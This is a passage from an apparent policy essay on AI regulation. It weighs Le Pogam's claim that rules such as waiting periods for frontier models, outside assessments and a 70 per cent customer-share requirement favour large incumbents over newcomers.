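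Le Pogam also argues that rules designed for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. How far this is true depends on the rule. A waiting period needs little paperwork and applies only to frontier models, so a small developer could ignore it until its own models reached the frontier. Outside assessments are harder for small companies because much of the expense is the same whatever the company's size. A 70 per cent share for customers would be hardest on a newcomer, which has to train a good model before it has many customers. Established companies could meet that requirement by selling more of what they already have. Legislators could exempt small developers, but the exemption would end just as a newcomer became a serious competitor.
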